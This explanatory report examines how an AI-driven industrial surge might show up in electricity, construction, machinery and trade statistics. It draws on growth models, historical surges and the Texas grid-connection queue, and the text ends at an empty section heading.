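# Physical signs of an AI-driven industrial surge in energy, construction and trade data

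## What is an AI-driven industrial surge, and where would it leave physical traces?

An AI-driven industrial surge is a sustained, broad acceleration of physical production caused by artificial intelligence and automation. It would reach well beyond the computing industry, into steel, machinery, vehicles, housing and whatever else people and companies wanted more of. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such a surge in some detail, but nobody has established that one has begun.

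An AI build-out has begun, meaning investment in the data centers, chips and power supply needed to run AI. It is easy to mistake for an industrial surge because it uses the same concrete, copper, transformers and electricity and raises the same statistics. But a build-out can run for years without a surge, as American construction in 2026 shows. Spending on data centers reached an annual rate of $105.19 billion in October, up from $1.64 billion in January 2014, according to Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. Over the twelve months to October, all other nonresidential construction except power projects fell by a combined 3.7%. Factory construction, which would presumably grow during an industrial surge, fell to its lowest level since December 2022. Both figures come from the builders' association ABC, as reported in Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7%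 in October*.

Much of what a surge would need leaves a record. Grid operators list requests for connections, customs offices log imported and exported machines, and statistical agencies survey builders and manufacturers every month. A physical sign is a measurable change in energy use, construction, equipment or trade that a surge would cause. A false alarm is a change in the data that looks like a surge but has another cause, such as a price rise or importers rushing to bring goods in before a tariff.

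### The three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch in detail how a surge might unfold. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a surge that feeds on itself. They call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers wear sensors (a phone with a camera would do), and AI systems watch, advise each worker, rearrange whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the average worker's output, that better-run firms could triple output again, and that people moving into manual work after losing office jobs could double it once more. They multiply these factors and round the result to a one-off gain of about ten times.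 Some evidence supports the first two factors, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But the calculation leaves out machines, materials and electricity, so a tenfold gain looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots are replicated by an array of factories rather than by copying themselves individually. The factories make parts for machines that make parts for more machines, until no step needs human physical labour. Growth then compounds, and the note's tentative estimate is that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. The reasoning is that small things take less time to make, just as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.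 Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed the same sequence in a later podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where the last stage is called "atomically precise manufacturing".

The first stage could raise output with few new buildings, so it would show up in data on freight, materials and output per worker before construction data. Robot factories would show up in statistics on buildings, machine tools and robots. Nanotechnology is so speculative that no existing statistic has a category for it.

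Davidson and Hadshar also argue that physical acceleration starts after the acceleration in AI research and is slower at first. They give three reasons. Thinking tasks are easier to automate, because there is plenty of written data to learn from and none of the practical difficulty of physical work. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they estimate that robot technology takes one to four years per doubling. And a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas it would take years to manufacture millions of units of a perfect humanoid robot. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, draw the same contrast between software, which developers can redeploy almost at once, and hardware, which requires years of manufacturing and construction. They add that even superhuman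 AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

They think AI research is not yet automated enough to set off a runaway acceleration, though it is probably getting close. If the order of events is right, a jump in construction or electricity use in 2026 is much more likely to come from the build-out than from a surge.

### Growth above 30% a year, and the doubts

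"Explosive growth" usually means that gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, grows by more than 30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this threshold, which is about ten times the recent growth rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) measures the 30% against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

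The case for taking an AI-driven surge seriously is that AI could remove a limit on growth. A company can reinvest its profits in more machines, but it cannot manufacture more people. For most of history, higher output did lead to a larger population. More ideas raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas, and this feedback loop sped up growth over the millennia. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI systems able to do nearly all human work would take the place of people in the loop, and that growth should speed up again.

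Erdil and Besiroglu quantify a version of this in which technology doesn't improve and savings buy both machines and AI workers. Growth passes 30% a year if the AI that replaces one worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. At their 2023 estimate of $15,000 per worker, a savings rate of 20% is enough. But a higher estimate of the human brain's computing power raises the cost tenfold, which makes explosive growth look unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 also covers only computation and leaves out the robot, a serious omission for physical production. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives runaway growth differently, from data and capital (including robots and data centers) accumulating together, and finds that either one alone gives only finite growth.

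Full automation may not be necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, if humans keep a fraction f of tasks and AI makes the rest almost free, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. If humans keep a quarter of tasks and bottlenecks are severe (ρ = −2), output still grows eightfold. That growth just reaches 30% a year if it takes eight years, but is about 7% a year if it takes thirty.

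So a lot depends on speed, and the better objections are about it. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss nine objections, of which bottlenecks, regulation and the pace of automation matter most for physical data.

Physical bottlenecks come first here because a surge would visibly run into them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the general point that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the hard limits are far away. Sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy that humanity uses, and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for a hundredfold expansion, or some 17 years of growth at 30%. China has sustained growth in factories and machines of around 10% a year, with bursts of 15%, and explosive growth would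 need double the higher figure. Their reply is fair about ultimate limits but weaker about the next ten years, when the constraint might be how fast a handful of turbine manufacturers can add capacity.

Governments could also restrict large training runs or bar AI from certain kinds of work. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades when so much money is at stake, noting that England's bans on exporting machinery and on skilled workers emigrating failed to stop industrial technology from spreading. But their discussion focuses on the training and use of AI, and gives little attention to planning law, environmental permits and grid connection rules, which a robot factory would face first.

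Automation might be slow, most obviously in general-purpose robotics. If a 10,000-fold rise in output were spread over 80 years, annual growth would never reach 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long delay is implausible. They also argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so steady automation would produce slow growth for a long time and very fast growth at the end. If they are right, years of ordinary-looking statistics are only weak evidence against a later surge.

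They rate each of these three objections "unlikely" (10 to 33%) to block explosive growth. If AI able to do most or all human work arrives this century, they think explosive growth is about as likely as not. Davidson judged it "plausible but far from certain". Respondents to the expert survey that Davidson consulted expected much slower growth. Every one of them thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year through 2100, although they weren't asked about advanced AI. Published scenarios differ widely enough to be a reason to look at data. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects some that range from an extra 0.12% a year, based on the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30% or more, based on that of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

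The 30% line marks the extreme case. A surge could fall far short of it and still show clearly in physical data. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if people insisted on human teachers and therapists, measured world output might grow slowly even while energy use or chip production exploded.

### From plan to output

A data center or factory leaves traces long before it produces anything. The steps below are listed in a typical order, though the order varies between projects.

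| Step | Data center | Robot factory | Where the step shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Often hundreds of megawatts | Often much smaller | Grid operators' connection queues |
| Permit | Building, air quality, on-site power | Building, environment | Local and state records |
| Construction | "Data center" spending | "Manufacturing" spending | Monthly construction statistics |
| Equipment orders | Servers, transformers, turbines | Machine tools, presses, motors | Order surveys, company order books |
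| Imports | Servers, chips, transformers | Machine tools, gears, bearings | Monthly trade statistics |
| First power | Demand climbs as halls open | Demand climbs as lines start | Utility sales, grid load |
| Production | Computing | Robots | Electricity use; industrial output and robot shipments |

A connection queue is a grid operator's list of projects waiting to be connected. A large load is a single customer that asks for a great deal of power, which in Texas means 75 megawatts or more. Trade statistics record each good under a customs code, a number from the international Harmonized System.

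The sequence can be untidy, as it was at the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, its development partner Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt power plant on the site in Abilene, Texas, and received approval six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. It chose turbines derived from jet engines when the wait for standard combined-cycle turbines had grown to as long as seven years. Anyone reading Texas permits could have known about the project months before the press reported it, but someone watching only the grid might have missed part of it, since a plant like this is on-site generation, power that a facility makes for its own use.

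Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, pieces together the histories of AI data center sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch data showing that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years before a site operates. Plans can also change after building starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives the example of OpenAI pulling out of an expansion at Abilene.

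No single statistic covers the whole project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a gigawatt of server power at about $44 billion, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware. Construction statistics leave out servers, so they omit roughly two thirds of this cost. Much of the omitted spending appears in import figures.

A robot factory would be harder to spot than a data center. It might need too little power to count as a large load, and its electricity use wouldn't stand out from that of other factories. Its machine tools and precision gears would be a better clue. A data center produces computing, which isn't counted as a manufactured good, while a robot factory produces machines for other factories, some of which may also make robots. A surge would consist of many such production chains, each starting others.

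### How to read the figures

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and energy is the total used over time. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, because a year has 8,760 hours. If it runs at 80% of full load, it uses about 7 terawatt-hours. Connection requests are given in gigawatts and electricity statistics mostly in terawatt-hours, so comparing them requires a conversion.

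A stock is the amount that exists at a point in time, and a flow is the amount that arrives or leaves over a period. If a country with a million factory robots installs 100,000 a year and scraps 60,000, its stock grows by 4% that year. If installations double, that flow rises by 100%, but the stock grows by only 14%. A surge shows up early in flow data, but the percentage rise in a flow overstates how much the stock is growing.

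Dollar figures can mislead in a similar way, because they rise with prices as well as quantities. If a country imports 100 transformers at $1 million each, and a year later imports 105 at $1.4 million each, the value of its imports has risen by 47% but the number of transformers by only 5%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) adjusts its main figures for seasonal variation but not for price changes, so a rise in the cost of steel or electricians can look like more building.

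The same release reports that builders did $196.3 billion of work in September 2026 and gives an annual rate of $2,186.1 billion. That is less than twelve times the monthly figure ($2,356 billion) because September is a busy month for builders. The bureau first scales the month's spending down to what a typical month would have been, about $182 billion (this is seasonal adjustment), and then multiplies by twelve. The resulting annual rate is a level of spending, which is different from annualized growth. When ABC's chief economist said data-center spending was rising at a 210% annualized rate, he was extending five months of growth to a full year.

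Publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the release of the first figure for it. For American construction spending, the lag is normally about a month. September's figure, for example, came out on 2 November. But after the government shutdown of late 2025, the first estimate for November 2025 did not appear until 27 February 2026, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026).

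The Census Bureau later revises its first estimates. It initially reported that construction spending fell 1.9% in September 2026. A month later it put the fall at 1.2%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Construction Spending Jumps More Than Expected In October* (2026). The fall shrank because the bureau had lowered its August estimate by more than its September one. Such a revision is ordinary, since the first revision changes total construction spending by 0.65% on average. The bureau also warns that a trend can take two months to establish for total construction and as many as eight for a single category, such as factories. A real upturn in factory construction that began in January might therefore not be distinguishable from noise until the August figure is published around the start of October.

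Leading indicators change before production does, and lagging indicators change after it. In the chain above, connection requests, permits and orders lead. Electricity use comes near the end, and annual counts of installed robots come later still. The early signals are the least reliable, because filing a request costs much less than building the project. If connection requests rise from 10 to 30 gigawatts while the share that developers build falls from 60% to 20%, they still build 6 gigawatts.

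## How large would the movements have to be?

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects Americans to use 4,306 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, according to CNA. Suppose the economy then grew by 30% in a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and each unit of output took as much electricity as before. Power stations would have to supply about 1,290 more terawatt-hours, equivalent to 147 gigawatts of load running all year. The EIA forecasts a rise of 90 terawatt-hours in 2026 and 64 in 2027.

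Energy intensity, here the electricity used per unit of output, could fall at the same time. If it fell by 5% over the year, electricity use would rise by 23.5% (1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235), or 1,012 terawatt-hours, an average load of 116 gigawatts. If it fell by 10%, the rise would be 17%, or 732 terawatt-hours, an average load of 84 gigawatts. For electricity use to rise by only the 2.1% that the EIA expects for 2026, intensity would have to fall by 21% in a single year.

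Slower growth is much easier to miss. The table gives the change in annual electricity use, in terawatt-hours, starting from the 2026 forecast.

| Growth in output over the year | Intensity unchanged | Intensity falls 5% | Intensity falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1,292 | +1,012 | +732 |
| 15% | +646 | +398 | +151 |
| 10% | +431 | +194 | −43 |

If output grew 10% and electricity use per unit of output fell 10%, the country would use slightly less electricity than before. Total electricity use is therefore a good test for the extreme case but a poor way to detect a surge of 10% a year, particularly because the weather also affects the total.

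This calculation treats homes, shops and factories alike, although a surge would presumably start with factories. The EIA expects industrial customers to buy 1,061 terawatt-hours in 2026, about a quarter of the total. If industrial output grew 30% and electricity use per unit of output stayed constant, industry would buy another 318 terawatt-hours, more than three times the increase expected from all customers together. American industry bought slightly more electricity in 2000 (1,064 terawatt-hours) than it is expected to buy in 2026, so even a few years of steady growth in its purchases would be unusual.

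The 30% case would also be hard to achieve in practice, because 147 gigawatts of load would need about 245 gigawatts of new power stations within a year if they ran at 60% of their capacity on average. Electricity supply might therefore limit a surge long before it used this much, so it is more useful to ask which industries could grow first.

### How fast could factories build more factories?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tries to answer this question using government data. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He estimates that if AGI and robots did all the work, physical output could double roughly every year. The calculations are in his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

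Estimates of how large the movements would have to be rest on input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The Census Bureau surveys businesses about their purchases every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the results, most recently for 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

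In a made-up economy with a single product, producing a dollar of output a year takes 80 cents' worth of buildings and machines. It also uses up 50 cents of materials and power each year, plus 10 cents of replacements for worn-out equipment. If nobody consumes the remaining 40 cents, it pays for half as many buildings and machines again, so the economy can grow 50% a year if there are enough workers.

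For the 398 industries in Binder's model the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of outputs and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the goods that each industry uses up, D the replacements it needs and K the buildings and machines it must have. Binder finds the highest g at which every industry can grow at the same pace. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

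The recipes in A and K are fixed, so steel, copper, machinery and power have to expand together. A motor factory that gets twice as much steel but no more copper can't make twice as many motors. In practice it could substitute some aluminium for the copper, but Binder leaves this substitution out of the main calculation. More steel requires furnaces and electricity, more electricity requires turbines and copper wire, and all of them require buildings.

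Binder's fully automated economy, growing at the maximum rate, would also produce a very different mix of goods. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% and data centers only 0.5%. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change. But on these figures, machinery would be more than thirty times as large as data centers, which are the main thing growing in the AI build-out.

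Machines supply the labour in the model. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working nearly around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and replaces 130. The figure of 130 relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in robot and chip costs wouldn't affect growth significantly. But in his own series, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if factories keep their present hours, which suggests a significant effect.

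The headline doubling time of one year also depends on what else the estimate includes. The next table shows doubling times in years from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with each row including everything in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Factories used as now | Factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
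| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of about half the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Doubling in three years means growing 26% a year, a little under the 30% line. That is still far faster than the American economy has ever grown. But the range shows how much the estimate of about a year depends on people reinvesting nearly everything, and Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment up, which is plausible for rivals in an arms race but less obvious for everyone else.

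These rates apply to an economy already reorganised around growth. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the present American economy would reach that state if full automation arrived at once and consumption stayed at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Utilities grow most slowly. With factories used as they are now, utilities first double in 4.3 years, an average of about 17% a year, and double again in less than two. Running factories around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it again to about four.

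If he is right about the sequence, a surge could be well under way in machine-tool orders and metal production before electricity use looked extraordinary, and the 1,290 terawatt-hours worked out above would be too much to expect in the first year.

### Objections to the estimate

The most important assumption is that machines can do every job in the chain. Binder thinks a few exceptions would do little harm. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is reasonable, but the limit falls quickly as the share of tasks left to people rises. If they still had to handle one in four, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings. His argument also depends on displaced workers, such as accountants, being able to do whatever the robots can't.

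Economists tend to give these leftover tasks much more weight. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model with such bottlenecks to American data and simulate further automation. Output is only 4% higher after twenty years than it would have been at constant growth, and 19% higher after forty. A gain of 4% over twenty years is about 0.2% a year. If electricity use per unit of output stayed constant, that would add less than 9 terawatt-hours a year to American consumption, which is too little to detect in the data.

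Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks past technology had automated. They also extrapolate from earlier automation, whereas Binder starts from a machine that can already do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to bottlenecks. Input-output tables can't settle that disagreement, because they describe what production needs, not which jobs a robot will be able to do. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) similarly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

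In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry could make up for long production times. But he added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a broader category might hide the problem. I think the reader has the stronger argument for the first few years, because we can't learn much about the few factories that make the most advanced chips from an average over all electronics factories.

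In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also uses the time it takes to make a turbine or transformer and excludes multi-year backlogs, reasoning that a backlog measures the length of the queue. His fast scenario also removes all regulatory delay. Both choices make sense for a theoretical maximum, but they make the model a poor guide to the first years of a real surge, when a developer facing a seven-year wait for a gas turbine couldn't skip the queue.

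Some omissions make growth look slower than it could be. The 2017 recipes suit human workers and include offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. In the third part, Binder redesigns production for cheap robot labour, using only existing or older methods, and gets doubling times of four to eight months. Older methods allow faster growth because they used less machinery per unit of output. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 as companies replaced workers with equipment. This part depends on many rough guesses, and Binder describes it as a grab bag.

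Binder also leaves out trade by assuming that the growing economy makes all its additional machines itself. A country starting a real surge would buy machine tools and electrical equipment wherever they were available, so it could begin faster than his model allows, and much of the early evidence would be in customs data.

### Two industrial surges of the past

The United States went through something like a surge between 1939 and 1944. Carter's index of industrial production, in *Index of industrial production-all utilities*, rose from 11.9 to 26.1, or 17% a year. The economy as a whole grew by 52%, or 8.7% a year, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. Electricity production rose by 73%, or 11.6% a year, from 161.3 to 279.5 terawatt-hours, according to *Electrical Power*, an online history of war production. Carter's index for utilities, which also covers gas, rose by a broadly similar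 63%.

Machine tool production rose earlier and much further. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reported in 1942 that the industry had made tools worth $450 million in 1940, already three times the normal amount, and $775 million in 1941. It expected $1.5 billion in 1942. It also noted that most weapons then in use had come from plants that opened in 1941, and that manufacturers had ordered the tools for those plants even earlier. According to the trade magazine American Machinist, machine tool production peaked in 1942, about a year before weapons production, and the industry made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years.

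But conditions at the start of the war made fast growth easier. The economy was still depressed in 1939, with idle factories and millions of unemployed people to draw on. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* attributes the surge in aircraft and tank production largely to the conversion of existing industry and to government money for new plants. Military spending rose from less than 2% of national output to 40%. Much of the growth in weapons production therefore came from factories changing what they made. An AI-driven surge could begin the same way, with car plants switching to robots and few new buildings going up.

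China's expansion from 2000 to 2011 lasted longer and involved far more new construction. In round numbers from official statistics, which outside economists have often questioned, the economy tripled, growing by about 10.5% a year. Electricity generation grew by 12% a year, from about 1,350 to 4,700 terawatt-hours. Steel production increased more than fivefold, from under 130 million tonnes to around 700 million. Imports of iron ore rose almost tenfold, from 70 million tonnes to nearly 690 million, and imports of machinery and transport equipment rose from roughly $90 billion to $630 billion. The machinery figures include price rises and many electronic parts that Chinese factories assembled for export, so they exaggerate the growth in factory equipment.

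China's expansion stands out for its breadth. Power, steel, ore and machinery all multiplied within about a decade, and no single industry could have accounted for it. The wartime expansion was broad within heavy industry, where aluminium, magnesium, synthetic rubber and shipbuilding all needed new plants and power, but much less so in civilian goods.

The two episodes also give a rough idea of how much electricity fast growth takes. The ratio of annual growth in electricity to annual growth in the whole economy was about 1.3 for the wartime United States and 1.1 for China. Electricity grew faster than output in both cases, so the first column of the table of electricity needs, which assumes constant intensity, is if anything too low. If output means industrial production alone, the American ratio is about 0.7, and electricity per unit of output fell by 4.6% a year, close to the 5% case.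 An analyst comparing a future surge with these episodes would have to use the same measure of output throughout.

The ratio can also fail entirely when industrial production and utility output move in opposite directions. Between 1944 and 1946, as war production ended, Carter's index of industrial production fell by 26% while the utilities index rose by 6%.

If American electricity use grew at the wartime or Chinese rate, it would rise by about 500 terawatt-hours in the first year from the level forecast for 2026. That is a more realistic benchmark for a surge than 1,290 terawatt-hours, and it is more than five times the increase the EIA expects in 2026.

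## What do requests for grid connections show?

A connection request is usually the earliest public sign of a large project, but also the least reliable, because it costs so little to file. By June 2026, companies in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts, about five times the most power the state's main grid has ever supplied at once. The large sites with permission to connect were using about 4 gigawatts.

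Texas has an unusually detailed public record of connection requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, keeps one queue for large electricity users and another for power stations and batteries. The two were easy to confuse in mid-2026 because they were almost the same size. In *ERCOT Update*, chief executive Pablo Vegas (2026) told the Texas Senate in July that customers were asking to connect 474 gigawatts of demand and developers 462.8 gigawatts of supply. The similar totals don't mean that supply will match demand, because solar and batteries make up about 72% of the supply queue. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and batteries only return power they took earlier.

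### How a customer asks for power

For years a company could join the Texas queue just by filling out an information form, according to KEDT's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. The local transmission company then studied whether its lines could carry enough power to the site, and ERCOT reviewed the study. Other companies often asked to connect nearby before the engineers finished, which changed the results, so the engineers had to start again. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, described this as a "study doom loop" in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026).

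Most requests had not even reached the study stage. The table splits the queue by stage, using figures that ERCOT (2026) gave for April.

| Stage | Meaning | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | ERCOT has too little information to begin a review | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under review | ERCOT is checking the studies | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | The customer has met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22.0 | 5% |
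| Approved, not operating | The site may switch on but hasn't | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | The site draws power from the grid | 5.9 | 1.3% |

ERCOT now wants to study projects in groups. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates ERCOT, approved rules for the first group, called Batch Zero. To enter it, a customer needed a completed study and a computer model of the site's electrical behaviour. Most customers also had to put up financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July (Mondaq, 2026). Customers sign statements about how ready their projects are, and ERCOT can demand proof, such as equipment orders, land agreements and construction contracts. A project that passes would receive a yearly allowance of power for 2028 to 2032, so a request made in 2026 can come two to six years before the electricity.

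The final step before construction of the connection is a contract. In November 2026 the commission's staff proposed a standard one, described in the National Law Review, under which customers would pay the full cost of their connection equipment plus a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. A minimum bill makes it expensive to reserve power that a site doesn't need, so contracted load should be much better evidence than requested load. Even so, the customers behind the utility AEP's 41 gigawatts of contracted load may not all switch on when they now expect to, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

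### From 63 gigawatts to 474

The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). BIC Magazine (2026) put it at 233 gigawatts early in 2026, of which only about 7.5 had connected. ERCOT then received 137 new filings, which its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) estimated in mid-March at about 140 gigawatts, not yet included in the total. By April the total was 445.8 gigawatts. It fell to about 438 by mid-June, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), then rose to the 474 that Vegas presented.

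Power use at these sites rose far less than requests did. In March, ERCOT had approved 9,042 megawatts to switch on and observed the approved sites using 3,883. In July, ERCOT (2026) reported 9,456 megawatts approved and 4,370 in use. Use therefore rose by about half a gigawatt in four months, while requests rose by some 240 gigawatts over roughly the first half of the year.

Counts of connected load also depend on the definition. The 5.9 gigawatts in the table is the sum of each site's highest demand ever, whereas the 4,370 megawatts is the sum of each site's highest demand in July. The difference of 1.5 gigawatts comes from these definitions, not from a fall in load. BIC Magazine's figure of 7.5 gigawatts lies between these counts and the total that ERCOT has approved.

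Unreliable requests also get into official forecasts. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast had peak demand reaching 367,790 megawatts in 2032, with more than 250,000 coming from large loads. The record, set on 22 July 2026, is 91,134 megawatts. ERCOT says such forecasts are wrong because so many data centers have asked to connect prematurely. According to its June newsletter, it skipped its May report on generating capacity and reserves because it had to sort the queue before it could adjust the forecast. Grid forecasts are partly based on the queue, so they are poor confirmation of what the queue shows.

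Data centers made up about 77% of the load requested in the Texas queue in November 2025 and about 90% in June 2026. That leaves roughly 52 gigawatts of other requests in November and 47 in June. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but they suggest that other demand was flat while the total doubled. The other requests include cryptocurrency mines as well as factories. An industrial surge should eventually increase requests from factories, and the queue shows no sign of this. That isn't strong evidence against a surge, because many factories are too small to enter the queue.

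### Duplicate and speculative requests

A request may not represent a real project for two reasons. A company that intends to build one data center may ask for power at several sites and build at whichever gets it first. Or a speculator may ask without the money, the land or a customer, hoping to profit from the rush for power. Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, distinguishes "real projects from paper projects". Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, has said much of the load "will not actually come here".

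Texas tried to discourage both with Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025. According to POWER (2026), the law requires a large customer to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, show that it controls the site and make a financial commitment before ERCOT studies the project. It also introduced a $100,000 fee. Early in 2026, BIC Magazine expected the fee to shrink the queue, but the queue doubled by June. This wasn't a fair test of the law, though, because in August the commission was still working on the main rule on security, fees and site control.

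The security of $50,000 per megawatt is much harder for some applicants to provide than for others. A one-gigawatt project has to put up $50 million, which is a serious obstacle for a speculator with an option on some farmland but only about 0.1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of AI data center costs. A large technology company could request a gigawatt at each of five sites and build at only one, and the $250 million it put up would still be under 0.6% of the cost of that data center. The security should therefore remove speculators more effectively than duplicates. The disclosure rule deals with duplicates directly, but only within Texas, so a company that requests the same gigawatt in Texas and Ohio could still appear in both states' totals.

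### The audit and the September sorting

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in the queue. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped allowing data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. According to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*, the audit has two parts. ERCOT checks the evidence behind applications to Batch Zero and removes any project whose applicant made materially false statements or doesn't reply. It also asks data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more about their ownership, public subsidies, water, electricity and on-site generators.

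In September ERCOT published a provisional sorting of the whole queue. It put 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in the top tier, called base load, and 158 projects (127.9 gigawatts) in a tier called studied load. It excluded the other 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts) from Batch Zero. The total of 496.5 gigawatts was higher than June's because requests had kept arriving.

Base load covers both sites that already operate and projects mature enough to need no further study, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process* (2026), so some of the 66.4 gigawatts is already in use. Projects counted as studied load have met the entry conditions, but their developers must wait to find out how much power they can have. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a total of 191.8 gigawatts for these two tiers, rather than 194.3, and quotes ERCOT's Chad Seely as warning,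 "These numbers will change."

Exclusion from Batch Zero shows even less about whether a project is real. In a preliminary July count, 274 of the 294 gigawatts excluded lacked a qualifying study, and the other 20 lacked the computer model. A serious project that started late would fail in the same way as a speculative one. Both can try again in the next batch, which ERCOT expects to open in the summer of 2027.

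ERCOT had not released the audit's findings by 3 December 2026. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings to the commission on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95% of projects had answered the survey. But only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, so outsiders probably won't be able to follow most projects by name.

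Even after the findings appear, approvals may reflect politics more than demand. Texas began issuing environmental permits to data centers again in November, but as of 28 November the National Law Review had found no public notice that the pause on grid connections had ended. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers. The grid pause exempts sites that ERCOT had already approved and those that generate all their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A long pause could therefore push developers to generate power on site, which would shrink the grid queue while construction continued.

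### How much of the queue might become real demand?

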